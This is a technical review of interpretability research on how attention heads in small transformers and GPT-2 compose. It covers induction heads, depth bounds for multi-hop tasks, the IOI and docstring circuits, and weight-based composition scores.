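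Many first-layer heads give some of their attention to the current token whatever the text, and the induction heads can learn to rely on these regular contributions. The first revision allowed for this by using first-layer attention patterns from another text, so the induction heads could not use anything in those patterns that depends on the actual words. This raised the total from 35% to 62%.

The second revision let queries and keys use the current token and the two before it. An induction head could then match a longer sequence, such as an earlier "D-urs" instead of "urs" alone when the current word is "Durs-ley". The total rose to 76%. In Elhage and colleagues' corrected diagram, the extra connection to a head that attends to the last several tokens may serve a similar purpose.

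Three of the first-layer heads tend to attend to every earlier copy of the current token. An attention pattern taken from another text puts that attention in the wrong places. The third revision therefore left those three heads and the previous-token head intact, which brought the total to 91%. This made the hypothesis vaguer, because it allowed the four heads to do anything.

The fourth revision treated the three heads as always attending to the current token when they contribute to the queries. The researchers chose this because a first-layer head's values depend only on the embeddings, so attending to an earlier copy of a token gives the same output as attending to the token itself. They also went back to a borrowed pattern for the previous-token head. This revision scored 86%, less than before, but it is much more specific about what the heads do.

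Some of the remaining loss came from the previous-token head, which doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, the tokeniser had split the apostrophe into two tokens, and the head skipped from "ve" back to "I". Adding a simple rule for such exceptions raised the total to 89%.

The model clearly composes its heads, but the standard diagram captures only about a third of what its induction heads contribute. Part of what it omits comes from three heads that feed the queries. These mostly pass on another encoding of the current token, which counts as Q-composition but brings in no information from elsewhere in the text. The 51% may also exaggerate their importance, because when their output comes from another text, it encodes a different token and the query searches for two tokens at once. However, the hypotheses recovered less of the loss when the researchers scored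 all tokens, including those after which induction rarely helps.

### Separating attention from copying

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) used a more artificial task, which allowed cleaner ablations. Each sequence shows two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeats one of the characters, whose label the model has to give. The labels are random in every sequence, so the model has to find the right one in the sequence itself. A two-layer attention-only model with 8 heads per layer reached 99.99% accuracy.

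Singh and colleagues first removed the first layer's direct contribution to the output, while the second layer kept the attention patterns and values it would normally have. Accuracy was still 99.98%, so the first layer matters almost entirely through the second. They then switched off first-layer heads and restored either the second layer's attention patterns or its values:

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with original attention patterns | Accuracy with original values |
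|---|---|---|
| All eight | 55% | 11% |
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads affect almost only where the second layer attends, while the other five affect almost only what it copies. This model therefore relies heavily on V-composition, unlike the one that Elhage and colleagues studied. Singh and colleagues suspect that some first-layer heads make the labels easier to copy. Their model learned a different task from Elhage's, so the two results don't conflict, but theirs rules out the general claim that small models use only K-composition.

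Guessing at random among the five labels would give 20% accuracy, so a model that scores 11% must be getting misleading signals as well as lacking information. When the patterns were intact, removing five heads also lowered accuracy further than removing all eight (to 34% rather than 55%). Singh and colleagues suggest that the previous-token heads can interfere with the values that the second layer copies.

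They also found a lot of redundancy. Removing any one second-layer head made almost no difference, except for the strongest, whose removal lowered accuracy by about 1%. That head alone achieved 98% accuracy, as did the other seven together. In the first layer, only one of the three previous-token heads seemed important when they were tested one at a time, but each could support at least one induction head when the rest of the layer was off. With the original values in place, one first-layer head and one second-layer head were enough for 90% accuracy. Cutting one connection at a time would have missed most of these connections.

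*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces a circuit with the same kind of composition in a small transformer that learned to predict sequences of states from how often one state had followed another. The first attention layer attends to the previous state, and the second attends to the positions that follow earlier occurrences of the current state.

*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studies masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens and can use the text on both sides. Every training run produced one dominant previous-token head and one dominant next-token head in the first layer, and induction heads in the second. Removing either dominant head reduced the induction score by about 2 nats, compared with 0.4 to 0.7 nats for heads that attend two positions away.

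A second, more specific test in the same paper has the model fill a gap between X and Y after seeing both "X A Q" and "J B Y". The X before the gap supports A, and the Y after it supports B. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards B, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards A. General damage to the model wouldn't produce these opposite shifts.

### When the connections form

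*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) tracked K-composition scores while a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters learned from ordinary text. The two first-layer heads and two second-layer heads that would later form the induction circuit began to compose between steps 900 and 6,500. The first-layer pair then developed into previous-token heads from step 6,500, and the second-layer pair developed into induction heads between steps 8,500 and 17,000. Later in training, the second-layer pair's scores with other first-layer heads fell.

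Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the basis for the circuit forms before attention or output measurably changes. Their measurements slightly complicate this, because attention to the previous token had already risen a little in some first-layer heads during the early stage. They found the same first four stages in five runs with different random seeds, but they don't claim that what happened inside this model holds for others. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports a more abrupt change on a synthetic task, with both kinds of head appearing at about step 200, just as the loss dropped.

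Scores that rise together don't show that one part needs another, so Singh and colleagues tested for dependence by "clamping" parts of the computation, or fixing them at their ideal result from the start of training. Normally, their model's loss stayed flat for a long time and then fell over about 200,000 training iterations. When they supplied a perfect first layer, the fall took about 75,000 iterations. This clamp also made the task somewhat easier, because it separated the information for matching from the information for copying. When they supplied perfect attention in the second layer, so that the model only had to learn to copy, the loss fell smoothly from the beginning.

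They identified three parts from a series of such runs that have to develop together. These are the first layer, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of labels. Adding more kinds of character delayed the matching, and adding more labels delayed the copying. Each part is little use without the others, which explains why the full model makes no progress for so long and then improves quickly.

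Muşat and colleagues worked out the order mathematically for a simplified two-layer model that matches items to labels. They proved that training can change the model's weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. In experiments, only three of these grew large by the end of training, and together they form an induction head. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another matches the final item to the items the labels have retrieved, and the third copies the label to the output. When they let only these three change, the induction head emerged slightly faster than before.

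The model learns copying first, then matching, then attention to the previous item. Copying can begin early because an untrained head attends to everything about equally. With $N$ pairs in the context, the correct label makes up roughly $1/N$ of the head's output, and copying this average is better than predicting nothing. Matching depends on what the first layer retrieves, but it can begin before that layer is trained because the layer's output already contains a faint trace of each label's item. Once copying and matching work, training strongly pushes the first layer to attend precisely. The time to learn copying grows in proportion to $N$, and the time to form the whole induction head grows in proportion to $N^2$.

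These proofs need strong assumptions. Besides the separated stream, they require all weights to start at zero, and the timing results also assume that only the three quantities can change and that the answer is always in the last pair. The order was different in Hoogland and colleagues' language model, where previous-token heads developed before induction heads. This is probably because attending to the previous token helps predict common phrases in ordinary text even without induction, while in the matching task it doesn't help by itself.

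### A task that doesn't need composition

A model may also compose its heads when the task doesn't require it. Adhikari trained tiny attention-only transformers on a symbolic version of IOI. Each input has a start marker, two different names, one of those names again and an end marker, and the model has to give the name that appeared only once. A one-layer model with one head gave each name a probability of about 50%, but a one-layer model with two heads was always right.

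The two heads don't compose, because they are in the same layer. Roughly speaking, one head adds the vectors for both names, and the other adds the correct name and subtracts the repeated one:

$$(\text{correct} + \text{repeated}) + (\text{correct} - \text{repeated}) = 2 \times \text{correct}$$

The roles of the real heads are less distinct, and Adhikari notes that the second head also contributes some of the sum. Still, this form of IOI needs only one layer, although GPT-2 small uses a chain of heads for the natural-language version.

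Adhikari's other model has two layers with one head each. It could have used the same solution by keeping the two heads' outputs in separate subspaces, but its second head came to depend heavily on the first. Adhikari takes this as a hint that composition is easier to learn than separate subspaces. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each head in this model has 8 dimensions instead of 4.

The abstract says that this model composes "primarily through query-key interactions", which fits the results poorly. The ablations of the second head's three inputs showed that it depends on the first layer's output in its values almost as much as in its queries, and much less in its keys. The main text concludes, more accurately, that the model relies on Q- and V-composition.

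Every training batch contained all 60 possible inputs, which left no unseen examples for testing, so the model could have reached perfect accuracy by memorising the answers rather than learning a general rule. Ablating the queries made the model wrong on all 60 inputs, compared with 56 for the values and 16 for the keys. A model that merely couldn't tell the two names apart would still be right about half the time, so the query ablation must have pushed the second head towards wrong answers. The size of the drop therefore overstates how much information normally passes through the queries.

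## Do chains of three or more heads occur, and which tasks require them?

A two-layer model cannot contain a chain of more than two heads. Whether a deeper model needs a longer chain is partly a mathematical question. If we can prove that no shallow transformer can do a task, we know without searching for a circuit that any transformer that does it has to combine information over several layers.

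### Repeating the induction step

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, define a task that repeats induction k times. Ordinary induction takes one hop, from the current token to the one after its latest earlier copy. In the k-hop task, the model repeats this step from each token it reaches. If $X_i$ is the token at position $i$, then

$$\text{find}^1(i) = \max\{\, j \le i : X_{j-1} = X_i \,\}, \qquad \text{find}^k(i) = \text{find}^1\big(\text{find}^{k-1}(i)\big)$$

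and the answer is the token at position $\text{find}^k(i)$. Take the sequence "b a e b c a b e b d e a". The token after the previous "a" is "b", so the one-hop answer is "b". Before that "b" there is another one, and the token after it is "c", so the two-hop answer is "c". There is no earlier "c", so three hops have no answer.

### One layer is too few

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that even one hop is hard for a single layer. They treat the transformer as a way for two people to communicate. Alice has a list of bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. Only Alice can send a message, and she doesn't know which bit Bob wants, so she has to send at least as many bits as her list contains.

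Suppose Alice's list is 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third bit. They build a sequence by placing one of Bob's symbols before each of Alice's bits. Bob's symbol is a question mark before the third bit and 0 before the others. A second question mark ends the sequence, giving "0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?". The correct induction answer is the token after the first question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over the tokens. Each token's weight and value depend only on that token, its position and the final question mark. Alice can therefore average over her own tokens and send Bob one vector and one total weight per head. Bob adds in his own tokens and computes the model's answer. With $h$ heads, $m$ dimensions and $p$ bits of precision, her message has about $hmp$ bits. A sequence of length $n$ contains $(n-1)/2$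 of Alice's bits, so $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$.

This shortcut fails for two layers because the second layer's inputs already mix Alice's tokens with Bob's. Two layers can do the task with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and precision that grows only as the logarithm of $n$.

The proof allows arbitrary functions before and after the attention step, so a bigger MLP would not help, but it doesn't rule out wide one-layer models. A single layer with GPT-2 small's 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit precision has an $hmp$ of about 147,000, while a text of 1,024 tokens requires only about 500 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why one-layer language models of ordinary width never formed induction heads in earlier experiments.

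*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) removes the limits on width and precision and limits only the number of heads. It proves that one attention layer with $k$ heads cannot solve the $(k+1)$-hop task. The proof starts from parity, the task of deciding whether a list contains an odd number of 1s.

The simplest case is one head and two bits. The head's output is a fraction, and its denominator, which comes from the softmax, is always positive. The sign of the numerator therefore decides the answer. Each term in the numerator reads only one token, so it has the form $F(x_1, x_2) = c + f(x_1) + g(x_2)$, and this means that

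$$F(0,0) + F(1,1) = F(0,1) + F(1,0)$$

If a negative $F$ means "odd", a correct model needs the left side to be at least zero and the right side to be negative, which is impossible. With $k$ heads, putting the fractions over a common denominator gives products of $k$ factors. Each factor depends on one token, so no product can involve all $k+1$ bits, and the same kind of cancellation follows. Rajaraman and colleagues extend the argument to multi-hop induction by encoding the bits in a suitable sequence.

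A layer with 12 heads cannot solve the 13-hop task, however wide it is. The result applies only to attention with a linear read-out and no MLP, and it doesn't show what a second layer adds. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that $k$ heads are enough for parity on $k$ bits, but for multi-hop induction they prove only the lower bound.

### Doubling the hops at every layer

Sanford and colleagues prove that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers with one head each are enough to follow $k$ hops, rather than one layer per hop. All positions compute their hops in parallel, so each position can use hops that other positions have already computed.

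Consider eight hops through this sequence of 17 tokens:

H I G H F G E F D E C D B C A B A

From the final "A", the hops lead to B, C, D, E, F, G, H and I, at positions 16, 14, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. One layer per hop, plus a layer for the previous-token head, would make nine layers. The construction needs five. For the last position, they work as follows:

| Layer | Position attended to from position 17 | What the head copies | Hops covered |
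|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | The previous token, B | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | That position's number and token: 16, B | 1 |
| 3 | 16 | Position 16's one-hop result: 14, C | 2 |
| 4 | 14 | Position 14's two-hop result: 10, E | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | Position 10's four-hop result: 2, I | 8 |

The first two layers form an ordinary induction head, linked by K-composition. From the third layer on, each head uses the position that earlier heads stored at the current token to decide where to attend (Q-composition), and copies the position they stored at the token it attends to (V-composition). When k is not a power of two, the model also stores a second position at each token, which changes only at the layers that correspond to the 1s in k's binary form.

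The matching lower bound depends on an unproved conjecture about parallel computing. The conjecture is that many machines with small memories, exchanging messages in rounds, need on the order of $\log N$ rounds to tell a single ring of $N$ nodes from two rings of $N/2$ nodes. Sanford and colleagues show that such machines can simulate each layer of a transformer in a fixed number of rounds. They then encode either one ring of $k$ nodes or two rings of $k/2$ nodes as a token sequence, in which every two hops correspond to one step around a ring. After $k$ hops, the walk has taken $k/2$ steps and is back at its start only if there are two rings. A transformer that solved the k-hop task in far fewer than $\log k$ layers would therefore refute the conjecture.

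This bound assumes that the number of heads times the dimension is smaller than $k$, and that $k$ grows with the length of the text but no faster than its square root. It gives only a rate of growth, so we can't use it to determine whether eight hops need four layers or five. *Fast attention mechanisms* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that simulating a transformer on $N$ tokens may take up to $N^2$ machines, so transformers could be strictly more powerful than the machine model suggests. The bound still holds, because the conjecture covers any polynomial number of machines. The paper also shows that the task doesn't require comparing every query with every key, since attention restricted to approximate nearest neighbours solves it at nearly the best possible depth.

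### What trained models do with the depth

A depth bound gives the minimum number of layers a solution needs. It doesn't specify which heads in those layers take part, or whether they double the number of hops covered at each layer or use some other scheme. The bound also applies to solutions that work on every possible input of a given length, whereas training only rewards a model for doing well on typical inputs.

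Sanford and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with two to six layers and four heads per layer on tasks of up to 16 hops. Each sequence had 100 tokens drawn from four letters. Each additional layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could learn, from one hop with two layers to 16 with six. According to the construction, five layers should be enough for up to 15 hops, but the trained five-layer model did well only up to 8.

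Models that were too shallow for the construction still had some success. Their vectors had 128 dimensions, more than the number of tokens in the text, so the models may have memorised much of the sequence and done the rest of the computation in their MLPs. Doubling both the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding a layer, so width can partly make up for missing depth in short texts like these.

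The attention patterns of the six-layer model resemble the doubling scheme. On a 16-hop example, one head in each of layers 2 to 6 attended to the position 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops back, while the scheme has 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8. By layer 5, each position holds information about targets at most four hops back, so a head that attends three hops back can reach only seven hops in total. If the model does follow pointers, some other head must supply the eighth hop, and the heads with the clearest patterns are only part of the chain. One head in the last layer attended 1, 3, 5 or 7 hops back, depending on the task's value of k. Sanford and colleagues compared attention patterns with the scheme but did not test the links by ablation, and they call the single example inconclusive.

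### One hop per head

Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, used ablations to study a similar task. In a retrieval problem with $D$ steps, the model receives pairs such as "C D", "B C" and "A B" and must predict where "A" leads. The same problem can occur in ordinary text. If an article mentions that llamas live in herds and that a cria is a baby llama, a model needs both facts to predict "herd" in a sentence about crias.

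Muşat proves that the last position cannot retrieve the answer in fewer than $\log_3(2D)$ layers. The proof treats attention as an exchange of facts and makes two assumptions. The first is that one position can attend to another only if they already share some information. The second is that it then receives everything the other position holds. Under these assumptions, each layer can at most triple the stretch of the chain that a position has information about. The second assumption overstates what a real head can transfer, so it doesn't weaken the bound. The first is a simplification, because a real head can spread its attention over positions that share no information with the current one.

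Muşat trained 64 transformers with one to eight layers to output only the final token of a three-step chain, and all of them failed. Models trained to output both the intermediate and final tokens did learn, and they always learned the first step first. A trained model may therefore fail at a task even if it has enough layers.

Three models with 12 layers and one head per layer learned the three-step task almost perfectly. Each used four heads, although three would have been enough, and most of the other heads did nothing useful. In all three models, the first useful head linked the two tokens of each pair, as a previous-token head does for induction, but the rest of the circuit was very different. Models of the same size, trained with the same recipe, can therefore learn different chains for the same task.

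A longer chain formed in a 24-layer attention-only model trained on a four-step task. After 450 passes through the training data with little progress, heads in layers 14 and 21 abruptly formed an induction head, which retrieved the first answer. Soon afterwards, a head in layer 22 began to use the induction head's output to retrieve the second answer. Heads in layers 23 and 24 then used the earlier heads to retrieve the third and fourth. The chain has five heads, roughly one per hop, while the doubling scheme would need four.

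When Muşat tested this circuit by ablation, the mean squared error rose only from 0.031 to 0.045, compared with about 1 for a model that always predicts zero. This is good evidence that the circuit as a whole is nearly sufficient. The heads appeared in an order consistent with later ones depending on earlier ones, but this is weaker evidence for any particular link. The circuit also contains several routes between the same positions.

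### A circuit for Python docstrings

When a language model is trained on ordinary text and code, nobody has designed the task to require a chain, so researchers have to look for one. One group did this in a four-layer attention-only model by searching for text that it predicted much better than a three-layer model did. They chose docstrings, the descriptions of a function's arguments in Python code. If a function has the arguments "load, size, files" and the docstring has already described "load" and "size", the next name should be "files".

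The model gets about 75% of such cases right, but it can solve them in more than one way, for example by counting lines. The researchers added extra arguments to the definition so that counting would give the wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 56%, which is still well above chance. On these prompts, the circuit they propose works in three stages:

1. In the definition, a second-layer head copies "size" to the comma after it. In the docstring, a first-layer head marks "size" as the word that came after "param".
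2. A third-layer head copies "size" from the comma to "files", so the position of "files" now holds the name that came before it. At the end of the prompt, after the latest "param", a second-layer induction head finds the earlier "param" and copies the word after it, which is "size".
3. Two fourth-layer heads at the end of the prompt look for a position in the definition that holds "size". They find "files" and copy it.

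Two chains of three heads meet in the last layer. The definition chain uses V-composition and then K-composition, and the docstring chain uses K-composition and then Q-composition. Both chains include the same second-layer head, which acts roughly as a previous-token head in the definition and as an induction head in the docstring, so a single label for it in a diagram would be inaccurate.

The best evidence for the definition chain comes from patching the whole residual stream at one position at a time. Information about "size" mattered mainly at "size" before the second layer, mainly at the comma before the third, and at "files" before the fourth, so it must have passed through those positions in that order, whichever heads carried it. To identify the heads, the researchers patched each head's output and looked at its attention pattern. They inferred the type of composition from the heads'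 behavior rather than by patching queries, keys and values separately. They were less sure of the first-layer head.

The patching results support most of the individual steps, but the whole circuit recovers at most about half of the model's performance, so much of what makes the model choose the right name lies outside it. Even the last step is far from precise, because the two final heads attend to all the argument names and give the correct one only about twice as much attention as the others.

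The researchers also don't know why the three-layer model failed. A chain of three heads fits into three layers, so the circuit doesn't appear to need a fourth. The smaller model may have had too few heads for the extra jobs, or training may never have found the solution, as in Muşat's models trained only on the final answer. The comparison between the two models is therefore not evidence that the task requires four layers.

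### Testing two links at once

In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) tested a chain more directly, using an encoder-decoder transformer. The encoder reads the whole prompt in both directions, and the decoder writes the answer while attending to the encoder's vectors. The encoder and decoder each had two layers, with eight heads for each kind of attention.

The prompt defines symbols and a function by example. A might be red, B blue and D pink, and "B S D" might give "pink blue pink". S therefore outputs the colors of the second argument, the first, and the second again, so the model should answer "A S B" with "blue red blue". The model got 94% of new combinations right.

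The circuit works with positions in place of meanings. To produce the first word, it runs two chains:

- On the key side, an encoder head tells each symbol in the examples where it stands in the question, so "B" learns that it is third. A head in the next layer passes this on to the matching colour, so "blue" now holds "third".
- On the query side, encoder heads let each colour in "pink blue pink" find its symbol in "B S D", so the first "pink" also holds "third". A decoder head reads this as it starts to write the answer.

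The output head in the last decoder layer then matches "third" with "third", attends to "blue" and copies it. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025), an earlier paper by the same authors, describes these steps with pseudocode and a model that reached 98%.

Tang and colleagues used a sequential form of path patching to trace the key side. They kept the route from one upstream head, through the values of the colour head, to the keys of the output head. They replaced all other direct inputs to those keys with averages and froze the output head's queries at their normal values. Then they measured how often the output head still attended to the right colour. This tests the chain itself, because the information could reach the keys only through both links, but it doesn't measure the model's final answer.

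A second experiment tested whether the chain affects the model's answer. The researchers swapped the positions of "A" and "B" at the start of the key-side chain and left the query side alone. If the chain carries positions, this should push the output head towards the other colour. Accuracy did fall, to 76%, and the logits of the correct words fell while those of the swapped words rose. Shuffling positions at random had no such systematic effect, so general damage cannot explain the result.

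The answer changed only part of the time because two other decoder heads also copy colours to the output. Removing any single head did little harm, so most steps have a backup head. The diagram shows one route that the model uses but omits others. Tang and colleagues found the same roles in a second model with three encoder and three decoder layers, but both models were tested on artificial tasks. In the original model, moving the function symbol from the middle to the front ("S A B") reduced accuracy to chance.

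### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

For a pretrained model with MLPs, the best-known long chain is the one that Wang and colleagues traced for indirect object identification. A one-layer model can solve a symbolic version of this task, so it doesn't need a long chain in principle. The question is whether GPT-2 small uses one. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

- Two previous-token heads record at "and" that the word before it was "John".
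- Seven heads act at the second "John". The duplicate-token heads among them attend to the first "John", and the induction heads attend to the "and" after it.
- Four S-inhibition heads act at the final "to". They attend to the second "John" and steer later heads away from the subject's name, which is what the "S" stands for.
- Three name movers attend from "to" to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.
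- Two negative name movers do the reverse and lower the score of the name they attend to.
- Eight backup name movers take over if the usual ones stop working.

The longest chain runs through four classes and uses all three kinds of composition:

| From | To | Later head's input | Information passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Keys | "John" came just before "and" |
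| Induction and duplicate-token heads | S-inhibition heads | Values | Where the first "John" is |
| S-inhibition heads | Name movers | Queries | Which name and position to avoid |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using path patching to find which earlier heads feed each class. They measured the effect on the logit difference, the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". When they replaced what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John", as expected from the diagram.

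Another test checked what the name mover heads copy. Passing the vector for a name through a name mover's OV matrix put that name among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is evidence about single heads, and the average head is a sensible baseline.

Each path-patching experiment controls one link but not the route the change takes afterwards. A change that enters the S-inhibition heads' values can reach the output through the name movers or by another route. The best evidence that the links form a chain comes from changing the information the heads carry. The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the repeated name and a stronger one for its position. When Wang and colleagues altered the position signal in the induction and duplicate-token heads, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% of the drop from patching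 the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. The information that matters late in the chain is therefore the kind that the earlier heads supply. However, this experiment doesn't restrict the signal to one route, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce a position signal.

If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" before the last clause made GPT-2 small wrongly prefer "John" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. This supports the idea that the model detects duplicates, though a different set of heads could make the same mistake.

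### Is the whole IOI circuit complete?

With the heads outside the circuit ablated and all MLPs left on, the logit difference was 87% of the full model's 3.56, a gap of 0.46. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model. The 87% result is therefore weaker evidence for the whole diagram than it may seem. Someone judging by faithfulness alone would choose the smaller circuit, even though it leaves out heads that can take over the task.

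Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. They removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, and checked whether they still behaved alike. When the removed heads were random sets or whole classes, the full circuit passed and the smaller one did not. But when they searched for the sets that made the full circuit and the model differ most, they found differences as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The smaller circuit did about as badly on this test. The full circuit is therefore missing something important, even though every head in it has a measurable effect under at least one ablation.

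The backup heads account for some of the difficulty. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then used path patching to find other heads that had begun to write the answer. Of the eight they selected, four closely resemble the name movers, two attend to both names equally, and two mostly follow the subject. They suspect that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, taught GPT-2 to compensate, but they did not test this.

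The name movers write most of the answer directly in the intact model, even though the drop is small when they are turned off. A backup head found after turning them off is real, but the intact model mainly uses a different route. This also matters for automated searches, because researchers often judge them by how well they recover this manually identified circuit.

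## Can composition be read from the weights alone?

Path patching measures a connection on particular prompts, so its results depend on which prompts the researchers chose. But the weights are the same for every input. If researchers could tell from the weights which heads communicate, they could draw a model's wiring diagram without running the model, then compare the diagram with circuits found by experiment.

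### The composition score

The composition score that Elhage and colleagues used for their two-layer model can be written as

$$C = \frac{\lVert W_2 W_1 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_2 \rVert_F \, \lVert W_1 \rVert_F}$$

Here $W_1$ is the earlier head's OV matrix, and $W_2$ is the later head's OV matrix for V-composition, its QK matrix for K-composition, or the transpose of its QK matrix for Q-composition. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ measures the typical length of a matrix's outputs when its inputs are random vectors with no preferred direction. The numerator therefore measures how much of a signal gets through both matrices, and the denominator cancels the overall size of each. The score is 0 if the later head reads from none of the directions the earlier head writes to, and it can't exceed 1.

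A singular value decomposition splits a head's matrix into 64 components. Each component picks out one direction in the input, multiplies it by a number called a singular value, and writes the result along one output direction. If $u_j$ are the earlier head's output directions and $v_i$ are the later head's input directions, then

$$C^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{64}\sum_{j=1}^{64} p_i\, q_j\, (v_i \cdot u_j)^2$$

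where $p_i$ and $q_j$ are each component's share of its own head's squared singular values. The squared score is therefore a weighted average of 4,096 squared cosines, and components with large singular values get most of the weight. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, found that for many of the highest-scoring pairs in GPT-2 small, a few dozen of these terms make up most of the total.

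This makes scores hard to compare between heads. The formula gives very different results for two extreme cases in a stream of 768 dimensions:

| | 64 equal singular values | One dominant singular value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible score | 0.125 | 1 |
| Typical score for random directions | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Standard deviation of the squared score, relative to its mean | 2% | 141% |

Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average composition score of random matrices of the same shape. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have an expected squared cosine of 1/768, so the typical score by chance is about 0.036, whatever the singular values are. Subtracting the average does not correct for the spread of chance scores around it. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. If every head had one dominant component, the highest score among these pairs would be about 0.14 by chance.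 Two heads with equal singular values could not score that high even if they shared all 64 directions.

Nick Turner and Jack Strand proposed a tighter denominator. They sort each matrix's singular values from largest to smallest, multiply the two lists entry by entry, and take the square root of the sum of the squared products. This is the largest value the numerator can have with those singular values, so the score can reach 1 for both kinds of head in the table. However, the chance level now depends on the singular values. It is about 0.29 for heads with equal singular values and still 0.036 for heads with one dominant component. A fair baseline for this version needs random matrices with the same singular values as the real ones, not just the same shape.

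The original score can also change when a transformer's weights are rewritten in a way that leaves its output the same, for example by folding the scale from normalisation into the neighbouring matrices. Yamagiwa and colleagues took the 20 highest-scoring connections of each type (into queries, keys and values), 60 in all. With GPT-2 small's original weights, 20 of the 60 involved at least one head with a known role in the IOI task. After they rewrote the weights, only 9 did.

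Another problem is that the score gives the same weight to directions that appear constantly in activations on ordinary text and directions that almost never appear.

### Looking for narrow channels

Even in a larger model, the score should pick out connections that experiments have already established. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested this on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. In that circuit, for example, duplicate-token head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0, both counted from zero) feeds the values of S-inhibition head 7.9, which feeds the queries of name mover 9.9. Such pairs did not reliably score higher than random ones. Path patching had already found these connections, so the result counts against the score rather than the circuit.

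They suspected that heads communicate through only a few directions, whose signal disappears in an average over thousands of terms. They therefore split the earlier head's OV matrix into its 64 components and scored each one separately against the later head's full matrix. A single component is a rank-1 matrix, which means that everything it writes lies along one direction $u$. Its singular value appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels:

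$$C = \frac{\lVert W_2\, u \rVert}{\lVert W_2 \rVert_F}$$

A component that contributes little to the earlier head's total output can therefore score as highly as one that contributes a lot. The later head's singular values still affect the score.

The signal became much clearer. Component 2 of S-inhibition head 8.6 (the third largest, counting from zero) scored 5 standard deviations above the head's average when paired with 9.9. The other three S-inhibition heads also had one dominant component each. Two components of duplicate-token head 3.0 had unusually strong connections to the values of the S-inhibition heads. On long sequences of random tokens, the output along these two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

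The method failed for K-composition. Merullo and colleagues found no component that stood out between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5. This may be because K-composition has to carry more information. A single number can indicate which of two names to avoid, but an induction head needs information about which of about 50,000 tokens came before each position. That probably takes many directions, none of which would dominate. Merullo and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, their method finds only channels that use few directions.

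They also tried to recover the rest of the IOI circuit without running the model. Starting from component 6 of head 7.9, they scored its connections to earlier and later heads, and many of the circuit's heads stood out. But they already knew which component to start from and which heads to look for, and they judged the match by eye. This is weaker evidence than finding a circuit in a model nobody had studied would be.

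### Does the model use these channels?

Merullo and colleagues deleted individual components and measured what they call the inhibition score, which is name mover 9.9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the component with the highest composition score from one S-inhibition head generally lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, though it had little effect for head 7.3. The drops are small, but each came from removing one of 64 components in one of four heads that do similar work.

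A better-controlled experiment kept only one component in each of the four heads. The inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when that was the component with the highest composition score, and to 0.04 when it was the one with the largest singular value. Both versions removed the same number of components, so general damage can't explain the difference. The direction in which a head writes most strongly was therefore not the one that mattered for IOI.

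The team could also control the name mover, head 9.9, by replacing the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of its main component's output direction. The sign and size of the multiple determined whether 9.9 avoided the first or the second name, regardless of which one was repeated. Random heads and other components did not give the same control. The effect of position fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the S-inhibition heads mainly send information about position.

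Swapping the signal in these channels between closely matched prompts reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 97.5% on average, but switched its answer to the other name in only 35% of cases. The channels therefore carry most of the information the model uses to choose between the names, though other parts of the model still affect its answer.

They then tested the same channels on another task. The model read a list of objects to buy, followed by the same list in a different order with one object missing, and had to name the missing one. Setting three of the components according to the position of the correct answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for lists of three. This shows that later heads respond to this channel outside IOI. The gain isn't evidence of a hidden ability in GPT-2, because the intervention gives the model information about the answer.

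Merullo and colleagues found a similar channel in Pythia-160m, a model of about the same size, but they first had to find the S-inhibition head by path patching. Pythia uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Its heads therefore have a different QK matrix for every distance between two tokens, and the usual Q- and K-composition scores do not apply.

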